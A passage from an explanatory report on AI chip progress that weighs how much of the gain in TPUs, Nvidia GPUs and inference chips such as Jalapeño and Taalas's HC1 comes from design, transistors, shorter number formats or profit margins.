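| More chips in each pod | 36x |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 2x |
| More power per chip | 3.4x |
| More 16-bit operations per joule | 15x |

Only the second and fourth rows could show a design gain at a fixed physical budget, and the fourth also includes better transistors. The 2017 chip used a 16 nm process, and later ones used newer processes. Bitcoin miners give an idea of how much newer processes help, because their design hardly changed. From the 16 nm Antminer S9 to the S21 XP Hydro of 2024 and the S23 Hydro of 2025, hashes per joule rose 8x to 10x. If TPUs gained as much from their transistors, design added only about 1.4x to 1.8x in 16-bit arithmetic, or around 3x to 4x with the move to 8 bits. This estimate is rough, since miners also saved energy by lowering the voltage, and a TPU's power rating includes its memory.

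That is better than Bitcoin's 1.7x if the shorter format counts, and about the same if it doesn't. Jouppi and colleagues also report that a block diagram of the 2017 chip still describes every training TPU since, and that later versions mostly added more and larger components. This fits the pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff described, in which a nearly unchanged design improves as transistors do. Google has a stronger case for its design of the whole system, which connects 9,216 chips with fast links and optical switches. Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured only single chips in their 2019 study, and they recommended system-level design as one way to keep improving after transistors stop getting better.

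Comparing chips made on the same process requires no model of transistors. *EN-T* (2024) plots the 8-bit performance of commercial AI processors made at 7 nm and finds that improvement slowed toward a plateau. The chips differ mainly in how data moves through their grids of multipliers. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025) traces much of the progress in AI accelerators to a few techniques, such as parallelism, data reuse, shorter number formats and sparsity.

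Nvidia's GPUs improved faster than Moore's law, partly because of a one-time gain from specialized hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of the best GPUs doubled every 1.32 years from 2007 to 2025. Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic hardware and matrix units in 2016 and 2017, which together brought roughly a tenfold gain. Without that step, the doubling time would have been about 1.75 years, and part of the remaining growth came from raising the power per GPU from 171 to 1,100 watts.

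AI could allow further steps because developers keep changing their models, whereas Bitcoin's hash function never changes. Each change can open up new ways to specialize, but it can also make a specialized circuit obsolete. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* argues that specialization stays attractive only while the operation it targets remains a large and stable share of the useful work. Matrix multiplication has met that condition for a decade, but chips already have dedicated units for it.

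## AI accelerators from 2012 to 2026

Nvidia's fastest AI chip of 2024 had about 5,000 times the peak speed of its counterpart from 2012. Most of that gain came from changes that chipmakers can make only once or a few times, such as adding matrix units and cutting numbers from 32 bits to 4. In a fixed number format, AI chips have improved by about 36% a year. Google's and Amazon's custom chips cost their owners far less than GPUs for the same speed, but most of the difference is probably Nvidia's profit margin.

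### From graphics cards to Google's first chip

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognizing photographs. Its error rate was 16%, compared with more than 25% for the winners of the previous two years. According to Dean, no other team used a neural network that year, but the vast majority did the next year. Researchers had known many of the main ideas for decades but lacked the computing power. GPUs supplied it, because they could do much more floating-point arithmetic than CPUs.

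Those GPUs had no circuits meant for neural networks. Google kept buying them for training but ran its trained models on CPUs. In 2013, it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would double the computing demand on its data centres, which looked unaffordable to meet with CPUs. It set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had the first TPU running in its data centres 15 months after starting the design. The matrix unit and its main buffer fill more than half of the chip, and control circuits take up only 2%.

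### What the first TPU study measured

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of the chip on six neural networks from Google's products. Two were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as text, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which process images or other grids. None was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

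Google compared its TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card, both of which it had in its data centres in 2015. The TPU and the K80 chip used the same 28 nm process. The TPU had a peak speed of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the K80 chip.

| Network | Weights | GPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) |
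|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 20 million | 2.5 | 41 |
| MLP1 | 5 million | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| LSTM0 | 52 million | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| LSTM1 | 34 million | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CNN0 | 8 million | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| CNN1 | 100 million | 2.7 | 71 |
| Geometric mean | | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Mean weighted by Google's actual use | | 1.9 | 29.2 |

Much of the spread comes from memory bandwidth. The TPU reads weights at only 34 billion bytes per second, about a fifth of the K80's bandwidth. LSTM0 does 64 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights, so its roofline limit is 4.4 trillion operations per second, under 5% of the chip's peak. It reached 3.7 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would roughly triple its speed and add 10 watts to its power use, while a faster clock would do almost nothing for the MLPs and LSTMs.

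A limit on response time also favored the TPU. Google's developers wanted answers within 7 milliseconds, which left little time to collect requests and process them together. On MLP0, the CPU reached 42% of its maximum throughput within that limit, the GPU 37% and the TPU 80%.

### Where the 30x and 80x come from

The study's headline figures are ranges of 15x to 30x for speed and 30x to 80x for operations per watt. The upper end of each range compares the TPU with the CPU, and the lower end compares it with the GPU. The 80x figure also excludes the power used by the host server, which the TPU needs to run.

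| TPU compared with | Power counted | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Accelerator only | 41x to 83x |
| CPU | Whole server | 17x to 34x |
| GPU | Accelerator only | 25x to 29x |
| GPU | Whole server | 14x to 16x |
| CPU running 8-bit code | Accelerator only | 12x to 24x |
| CPU running 8-bit code | Whole server | 5x to 10x |

The CPU in the study did floating-point arithmetic while the TPU used 8-bit integers, and the 8-bit rows correct for that difference. Haswell chips can also process 8-bit integers, but Google had written 8-bit code for only one of the six networks, which then ran about 3.5 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that if all six networks gained as much, the 41x to 83x would fall to 12x to 24x. The last row applies the same correction to whole servers. The weighted speed advantage would drop from 29x to about 8x.

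The TPU's lead also depends on which GPU it is compared with. The Next Platform's *Google Rounds Out Insight into TPU Architecture and Inference* called the K80 a baffling choice, since its strength was training. But Google required error-correcting memory, which ruled out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs, and Nvidia's P40 was not yet on sale in early 2015. When the P40 arrived in 2016, it could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which cut the TPU's lead in peak speed from 33x to 2x within about two years. The TPU still led by 6.5x per watt of rated power, despite its older transistors.

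The fairest estimate of the design gain is the TPU's 14x to 16x over the K80, because both chips used the same process and the figure covers whole servers. Part of that gain comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which the K80 could not do quickly. If 8-bit arithmetic would also have sped up the K80 by 3.5x, the rest of the TPU's design accounts for a gain of about 4x.

### Matrix units and shorter numbers

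Nvidia put matrix units into its GPUs in 2017, starting with the V100. An ordinary instruction multiplies and adds single numbers in each of many parallel lanes. A matrix instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, which share the overhead of one instruction. The chip fetches each number in the two multiplied matrices once and uses it in four multiplications.

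The V100 can run with or without its matrix units, so their effect can be separated from that of shorter numbers. According to Epoch AI, the chip does about 16 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), 31 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic without the matrix units, and 125 trillion with them. Halving the number length therefore made it about 2x faster, and using the matrix units made it another 4x faster.

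Each later generation added shorter number formats. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The 16-bit figures from the V100 onward, and all figures for shorter formats, are for matrix units.

| GPU | Year | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.9 | | | |
| P100 | 2016 | 9.3 | 19 | | |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | | |
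| A100 | 2020 | 20 | 310 | 620 | |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 | |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 4,500 | About 10,000 |

Training is harder than inference in short number formats because it involves both very large and very small numbers. Google's bfloat16 format, which covers a wide range, was an early solution. The H100 introduced 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which cover a wider range than 8-bit integers.

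Range becomes a serious problem with 4 bits. The usual 4-bit floating-point format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To store a matrix whose largest entry is 600, the software first divides every entry by 100, and entries below 25 then round to zero. Giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor limits this loss of precision to the blocks that contain large entries. Nvidia calls these microscaling formats and added hardware for them in its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

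Specializing a chip for one number format can also make it slower in another. Epoch AI lists the newer Blackwell Ultra at 160 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, a 28th of the B200's speed, although it is slightly faster than the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Developers take years to adopt the new number formats that chips support. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. The two common 16-bit formats each reached half of new models around their third year and became the default within five years. On that pattern, FP8 would become standard by about 2028, six years after the H100. The developers that publish the fewest details may be ahead of this schedule, since they tend to adopt new formats early.

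### Nvidia's 1,000x, factor by factor

In 2023 Dally showed a chart in which Nvidia's single-chip inference speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100, a gain of 1,000x in ten years. He divided it into four factors:

16 (number format) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

By this account, design contributed 400x and better transistors only 2.5x. However, the chart compares 32-bit operations on the K20X with 8-bit operations on the H100 in a mode that skips half the multiplications. The same total can also be split differently using the two chips' ratings.

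| Source of the gain | Dally's factor | Factor from chip ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Better transistors | 2.5x | 17x, including larger chips and more power |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5x | 7.3x |
| Shorter numbers | 16x | 4x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Total | 1,000x | About 1,000x |

Ordinary FP32 speed grew 17x, from 3.9 to 67 trillion operations per second, without using matrix units or shorter number formats. The H100 runs 7.3 times faster when it uses its matrix units in TF32, and going from TF32 to 8 bits gains another 4x.

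Dally's larger figure for number formats follows the square rule for multipliers, but in practice each halving of bit width has only doubled a chip's speed. His 2.5x gain from the manufacturing process probably includes only the improvement in each transistor. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, a chip of fixed size also has about 20 times as many transistors at 5 nm as at 28 nm. Nvidia needed those extra transistors to build its matrix units, but Dally attributes the resulting gain to design.

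Design contributed a 400x gain by Dally's count and about 60x by the other. Both are far more than the 2x that design contributed to Bitcoin miners after the first ASIC, when physical resources contributed 300x. But the K20X predates the switch to specialized circuits, so the closer parallel is Bitcoin's move from GPUs to ASICs, which improved energy efficiency by about 420x on the same 28 nm node. Nvidia made a similar move in stages, adding specialized circuits to a chip that stayed programmable. In Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally says the result is as efficient as a dedicated accelerator.

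Dally's 2024 update suggests that these stages are running out. It adds the B200 at 20,000 trillion operations per second, 5,000 times the K20X, with 1,250 times its energy efficiency. The difference between the two ratios means that the B200 draws about four times as much power. The gain over the H100 is 5x, and his factors explain nearly all of it:

- 2x comes from 4-bit numbers.
- 2x comes from joining two of the largest chips a factory can print into one GPU.
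- 1.2x comes from better transistors.

The factors for complex instructions and sparsity did not change, so Dally's figures show no design gain in that generation apart from the shorter format.

### Steady growth and one-time jumps

Epoch AI's trends help to separate growth that continues every year from gains that happen once.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 36% | 2.3 years |
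| 16-bit operations per joule | 40% | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The speed trend comes from Epoch AI, which reports a similar rate for 32-bit arithmetic. The energy figure comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). Matrix units and shorter number formats added jumps on top of the steady trend, and Epoch AI attributes about half of the overall improvement since their introduction to these jumps.

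Recent Nvidia chips fit the steady rate when compared in the same number format. Peak 16-bit speed rose from 990 trillion operations per second on the H100 to 2,500 trillion on Blackwell Ultra in just under three years, or 37% a year. Over the same period, FP32 speed without matrix units rose only from 67 trillion to 80 trillion, because Nvidia put its additional transistors elsewhere.

Performance per dollar has grown less regularly. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The 49% average is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers only three years and one such switch. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36% to 66%, and its *Trends in AI* still had the 49% figure in November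 2026.

This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. This removes most, but not all, of the effect of shorter formats. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100, but its 16-bit speed is only about 130 times as high. The rest of the gain must come from short-format arithmetic, whose speed rises by a larger factor than the number of bits falls.

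The GB300 also costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, so the gain per dollar is 37x in just over nine years, or 47% a year. The P100 had no matrix units. If those units account for a factor of 4 of that gain, as on the V100, the remaining growth is about 27% a year.

### Custom training chips catch up with GPUs

Google's first TPU could only run trained models. The second, in 2017, could also train models and had the fast links between chips that training needs. By the third generation, according to Dean, Google was connecting 1,024 chips into a single machine. Amazon followed in 2022 with Trainium, which it builds for its own use and for its cloud customers.

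Below are peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second.

| Years | Nvidia | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100: 125 | TPU v2: 45 | |
| 2020–21 | A100: 310 | TPU v4: 280 | |
| 2022–23 | H100: 990 | TPU v5p: 460 | Trainium1: 190 |
| 2024 | B200: 2,200 | TPU v6e: 920 | Trainium2: 670 |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra: 2,500 | Ironwood: about 2,300 | |

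The figures come from Epoch AI, except for Ironwood's, which is calculated from the growth factors since TPU v2 in the previous section. None of the custom chips was faster than the best GPU of its time, although Ironwood came close. Size explains some of the earlier gap. A B200 has two large dies, each performing about 1,100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only 20% more than a TPU v6e.

Google is now receiving its newest chips in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That averages 2.5 H100s per chip, about the level of Ironwood and Blackwell.

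### Engineering efficiency or profit margin

Custom chips are much cheaper for the performance they offer. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and Trainium2 offered 4.4 times. Two of Nvidia's Blackwell products, the GB300 and the GB200, offered 2.3 and 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar. The estimates imply that a TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100. An H100, which has almost the same 16-bit speed, cost $26,000.

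The two prices aren't comparable, as Epoch AI points out. Google and Amazon pay the cost of production plus their manufacturing partner's margin, while the buyer of an H100 also pays Nvidia's margin, which is higher. Removing it takes one step:

engineering advantage = price advantage × (1 − Nvidia's margin as a share of its price)

The fairest comparison for the TPU v6e is the GB200, which Nvidia introduced in the same year. This table uses assumed margins to show how much the results depend on them.

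| Chip | Advantage over GB200 at the prices paid | With a 60% margin removed | With a 75% margin removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 3.3x | 1.3x | 0.8x |
| Trainium2 | 2.5x | 1.0x | 0.6x |

The calculation is biased slightly against the custom chips because their prices still include the partner's margin, but it also leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on designing them. Even so, it shows that a margin in this range could explain most or all of the price advantage.

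Energy efficiency is a useful check because it doesn't depend on sellers' profit margins. In 2024 Rahman put Meta's custom chip, MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule and the H100 at 1.4 trillion, a 1.5x lead for MTIA. MTIA is a much smaller chip, with less than a fifth of the H100's speed. Blackwell Ultra has since narrowed the lead to about 1.2x, with about 1.8 trillion operations per joule at its maximum rated power of 1,400 watts.

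Chips can still differ in real training in ways their peak ratings don't show, and there is little evidence about these differences. MLPerf Training, a test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. In the June 2026 round, 197 of the 227 results ran on Nvidia chips, according to the investor site What The Chip Happened. MLCommons' list of participants includes Google but not Amazon, so Amazon has no official result to compare with Nvidia's.

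Google entered its TPU v6e (Trillium) in an earlier MLPerf Training round, with clusters of 512 to 3,072 chips. In Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training*, the analyst Karl Freund wrote that Trillium's time of 102 minutes on 512 chips looked good only at first sight. Google kept Ironwood out of the 2026 MLPerf inference round, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

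MLPerf records are a poor way to compare chips unless the runs use the same number of them. In November 2025 Nvidia reported training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, to the required accuracy in 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs. By June 2026 it had reduced the time to 7.07 minutes, but on 8,192 GPUs. The newer run took 29% less time but used 13% more total GPU time.

The engineering gain of a custom training chip over the best GPU of its generation is probably at most 1.5x, and possibly nothing. This is consistent with the limit of about 1.25x from removing instruction overhead, since better memory and data movement could add a little more. A company large enough to design its own chips can gain more per dollar, perhaps 2.5x to 3.3x, but mostly by not paying Nvidia's margin. Other buyers would get the same benefit if Nvidia cut its prices.

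### How many more halvings

Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would reach the minimum of one bit. Until recently, it was uncertain whether 4 bits were enough for training. In May 2025, Epoch AI still described stability at such low precision as a challenge.

A year later chipmakers were using 4-bit training in public tests. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, presented what it called a production-ready 4-bit training recipe and used it for both of its language-model tests in the June 2026 round of MLPerf. MLPerf runs must reach a set accuracy, so this is good evidence that 4-bit training works on those tasks. But the tasks are small enough for large clusters to finish in minutes, while training a leading model takes months, which gives rounding errors far more time to build up.

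Another result from the same round suggests how much shorter numbers help in practice. What The Chip Happened calculates that eight GB300 GPUs fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 70B 5.4 times as fast as eight H200s, the H100's successor with more memory. The GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so shorter numbers, better memory and newer software together would have to supply the other 2.1x. Software alone can supply much of that, since Dally reported that it made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast in MLPerf over two and a half years. Customers also tend to see smaller gains than the benchmark shows. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* mentions companies that trained between 1.4 and 3 times as fast after moving to Blackwell systems.

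Rounding becomes very coarse below 4 bits. Dally compared ways of using four bits to store the size of a number. The worst rounding error is 33% with whole numbers, 13% with floating point and 9% with a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale has 16 values, each about 19% larger than the one before. With only two bits to cover nearly the same range, the values would be 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the worst error would be 41%.

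Scaling factors also take up a larger share of memory as numbers shrink. An 8-bit factor shared by 32 numbers adds a quarter of a bit to each, so going from 4 bits to 2 reduces storage from 4.25 bits per number to 2.25, a factor of 1.9 rather than 2. Some steps of training also need longer numbers, so shorter formats speed up only part of the work. If matrix multiplications take 80% of the time and become twice as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.67x.

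A developer who now trains in 16 bits could therefore gain up to 4x by moving to 4-bit arithmetic on chips already on sale, and one who trains in 8 bits could gain up to 2x. Moving to 2 bits would add at most another 2x, if anyone can make it work. Chip designers have almost no room left to halve precision again, but if developers adopt 4-bit training as slowly as they adopted earlier formats, new models will keep benefiting from lower precision into the early 2030s.

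## Inference-only and single-model chips

Chips that only run finished models can improve on GPUs by more than training chips do, but they are less flexible. OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, though newer transistors and memory probably explain most of that. A chip from the startup Taalas, with one model built into its circuits, answers a single user 48 times as fast as a Blackwell GPU. When the GPU serves many users at the same time, the Taalas chip produces only about 5 or 6 times as many tokens per joule.

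### Leaving out training

Inference needs less precise arithmetic than training, so an inference-only chip can use more of its area for low-precision number formats. Its designers can also tailor its memory and the links between chips to text generation. Google split its eighth TPU generation into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. A chip like the 8i still runs many different neural networks, so its owner gives up little besides the ability to train them.

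OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom and presented it at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. (It is unrelated to the Bitcoin miner of the same name.) Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe it in *OpenAI Jalapeño* as a general inference chip that isn't tied to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's engineers also ran the video game Doom on it.

The table compares peak speeds in 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity. One PFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations per second. Nvidia began shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, around the time of the conference.

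| Chip | PFLOP/s | Rated watts | Trillion operations per joule | Jalapeño's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | 13.4 | 700 | 19.1 | |
| Blackwell Ultra | 15 | 1,400 | 10.7 | 1.8x |
| Rubin, per compute die | 17.5 | 900 to 1,150 | 15.2 to 19.4 | 1.0x to 1.3x |

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* also lists 20 PFLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra, but that figure assumes sparsity. Comparing it with Jalapeño's 13.4 PFLOP/s would understate the lead as 1.3x.

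The lead also depends on the number format. Jalapeño does only 3.4 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, a quarter of its 4-bit speed. Tom's Hardware gives 10 PFLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra at 8 bits. That figure probably assumes sparsity too, since the similar B200 does 4.5 PFLOP/s without it. If so, Jalapeño leads by only about 1.4x at 8 bits.

Rubin is the fairest baseline for separating the effect of Jalapeño's design from that of newer technology. Its compute die is about the same size as Jalapeño's and uses the same 3 nm process, while Blackwell uses a 4 nm one. Rubin and Jalapeño also both have HBM4, the latest version of the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor. Jalapeño's peak arithmetic per watt is at most 1.3 times Rubin's and may be the same.

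### Jalapeño on real models

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open-weight models. Each cell gives Jalapeño's result first.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kW | Fastest speed for one user (tokens per second) | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
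| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9x) | 1,459 vs 535 (2.7x) | 1.03 vs 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7x) | 700 vs 169 (4.1x) | 1.65 vs 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5x) | 694 vs 182 (3.8x) | 1.56 vs 5.31 |

The peak figures count tokens read as well as tokens written. They are also per watt of rated power, which favors the 700-watt Jalapeño. Per chip, the GB300 processes 20% to 30% more tokens than Jalapeño.

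Jalapeño's lead is close to the 1.8x difference in peak arithmetic when there are many users. It does better with one user, when memory and communication delays matter more. It reads 15.4 trillion bytes per second from memory, nearly twice as many as Blackwell Ultra, at half the rated power. At full power, it uses 5.7 picojoules per bit read, compared with 22 for Blackwell Ultra and 7 for the Jasminer server that mined Ethash.

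OpenAI also reports 54 to 104 times the throughput of Nvidia's systems at equal speed per user. These ratios apply at the fastest speed Nvidia's systems can reach, where those systems have almost no capacity left for other users. At 169 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek R1, the GB300 handles 118 tokens per second per kilowatt across all users, about 1% of its peak.

Shan and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark, watched tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that Jalapeño's answers were about as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied the numbers. The test used separate requests, each with about 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which are easier to serve than long conversations.

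Nvidia's customers can narrow the gap by using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. When the GB300 used it on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt fell from 1.7x to 1.5x and its lead in response time from 3.6x to 2.2x, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Jalapeño was not yet using the technique.

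There is less evidence on how Jalapeño compares with Rubin. Shan and colleagues use Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July 2026, and find that Jalapeño produces more output tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding in those results and Jalapeño didn't, so Jalapeño's advantage on real models could exceed its advantage in peak arithmetic, which is at most 1.3x. A revised Jalapeño should also do about 25% more per watt than the version tested. However, Nvidia's software for Rubin was still immature.

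### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras avoid external memory during text generation by keeping a model's parameters in SRAM, the fast memory built on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits. SRAM takes up a lot of area, so a large model needs a lot of silicon. Groq spreads the model over many chips, while Cerebras makes a single chip out of most of a silicon wafer.

This makes them fast for each user. *From LLM to Silicon* collects speeds for one user of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Nvidia's B200 generates 353 tokens per second, Groq's system 594 (1.7 times as many) and Cerebras's 1,981 (5.6 times as many). The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured the Groq and Cerebras systems, while Taalas measured the B200.

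Speed for one user is a poor guide to energy efficiency. In the same comparison, the Cerebras system draws an estimated 15 kilowatts, which works out to 0.13 tokens per joule for a single user, compared with 0.35 for the B200. Both would be much more efficient when serving more users.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured this effect on an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU. The GPU ran Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and each user's conversation contained about 16,000 tokens.

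| Users | Time between a user's tokens | Tokens per second, all users | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 ms | 445 | 0.99 J |
| 4 | 2.95 ms | 1,284 | 0.46 J |
| 16 | 6.35 ms | 2,346 | 0.35 J |

With sixteen users, the GPU produced five times as many tokens and used about a third of the energy per token, but each user waited three times as long. A chip designed for speed can therefore easily beat a GPU serving few users but lose to one serving many.

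Energy per token also depends on the length of the answer. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on an H200, with 16 requests at a time. The model used 7.46 joules per token for 10-token answers but only 0.72 joules per token for 512-token answers, because the longer answers spread the fixed energy of processing the prompt over more tokens.

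Claims that on-chip memory saves a lot of energy often rely on comparisons with a GPU serving very few users. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) credit chips such as Groq's and Cerebras's with 4 to 20 times the energy efficiency of general processors. Their figures show Cerebras's chip generating 3.7 times as many tokens per joule as the H100 on GPT-OSS 120B. But those figures imply that the H100 generates only 45 tokens per second in total, and batching could improve its efficiency by far more than 3.7 times. On-chip memory clearly makes chips faster for each user, but there is little evidence that it saves energy compared with a busy GPU.

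### Fixing the architecture

A more specialized chip is built for only one type of neural network. Etched, a startup, designed its Sohu chip for the transformer and built that network's sequence of operations into the circuits. The owner can still load new parameters, but other types of network will run inefficiently or not at all.

If such a chip keeps its parameters in external memory, it can improve only slightly on a GPU. Removing instructions gains at most about 1.25x by Dally's overhead figures, and fixed circuits don't make memory faster. Shan and colleagues add that Etched's chips have very large systolic arrays, which can sit partly idle unless many requests arrive together or the model's dimensions fit the array.

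The gain could be much larger if the whole model fits on the chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for the startup Exstill, designed a 575 mm² chip for one model architecture, with room on the chip for both the parameters and the key-value cache. It exists only as a detailed circuit simulation. They first calculated the energy of the arithmetic alone for Qwen3-1.7B:

3.6 billion multiply-and-add steps × 0.246 pJ = 0.89 millijoules per token

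The simulated chip uses 3.4 times this minimum, or 3.0 millijoules. The B300 uses about 330 times as much with one user and 115 times as much with sixteen. Part of Exstill's headline gain of 690x comes from a redesigned model that needs less arithmetic.

Adding users can't close this gap, because the GPU has to read a separate cache for each conversation. Going from 12 to 16 users lengthened each step by 1 millisecond, or 0.25 milliseconds per extra user. At the 869 watts the GPU was drawing, each token would therefore use at least 0.2 joules, however many users shared the parameters. That is still about 70 times as much as on the simulated chip.

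This result applies to a small model with long conversations, a combination that suits on-chip memory unusually well. Even then, the chip has room for only one 16,000-token conversation with the original Qwen model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that better-tuned GPU software would roughly halve their ratios, although it wouldn't reduce the memory traffic.

### Building the weights into the circuit

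Taalas went furthest by building the model's weights into the chip. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes when it prints the chip's wiring. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the company says a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it. SRAM on the same chip holds the key-value cache and small adjustments customers make to the model.

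Taalas keeps the circuit secret, but Liu and colleagues published a different design that shows how wires can represent weights. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so the chip can add up all the inputs that share a weight and multiply once. For the inputs 2, 4, 1 and 6 and the weights 3, 3, 5 and 3:

3×2 + 3×4 + 5×1 + 3×6 = 3 × (2 + 4 + 6) + 5 × 1 = 41

A chip built for a single model can add together the inputs that share a weight value before multiplying, so it needs only one multiplier per value. In GPT-OSS 120B, each output combines 2,880 inputs, and 16 multipliers can replace 2,880. The weights determine only which group each input is wired to, so a new model needs new wiring but can use the same transistor design underneath. Taalas similarly changes only two metal layers for each new model.

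Taalas reports 16,960 tokens per second for one user at about 200 watts per card. *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (CNX Software, 2026) describes a trial of the public demonstration, which displayed speeds of 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions.

A fair comparison of efficiency needs a GPU that is serving many users at once. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a record of 18,370 tokens per second per GPU on the same model. It doesn't name the GPU, so the table's range covers Blackwell chips from 1,000 to 1,400 watts.

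| Chip | Tokens per second | Watts | Tokens per joule | HC1's lead per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, one user | 16,960 | 200 | 85 | |
| B200, one user | 353 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 240x |
| Blackwell GPU, many users | 18,370 | 1,000 to 1,400 | 13 to 18 | 4.6x to 6.5x |

The busy GPU produces slightly more tokens per second than the HC1, and the HC1's lead in tokens per joule drops from 240x to between 4.6x and 6.5x. These figures assume the HC1 works on one request at a time. If it can overlap several, its total output would be higher.

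The two tests also differ in that MLPerf has the GPU write short summaries of long news articles, while Taalas used prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. The GPU would probably do better on Taalas's test than it did on MLPerf. The HC1 also stores its weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. He says the second generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers. On the other hand, the HC1 is at a disadvantage because its 6 nm transistors are older than Blackwell's.

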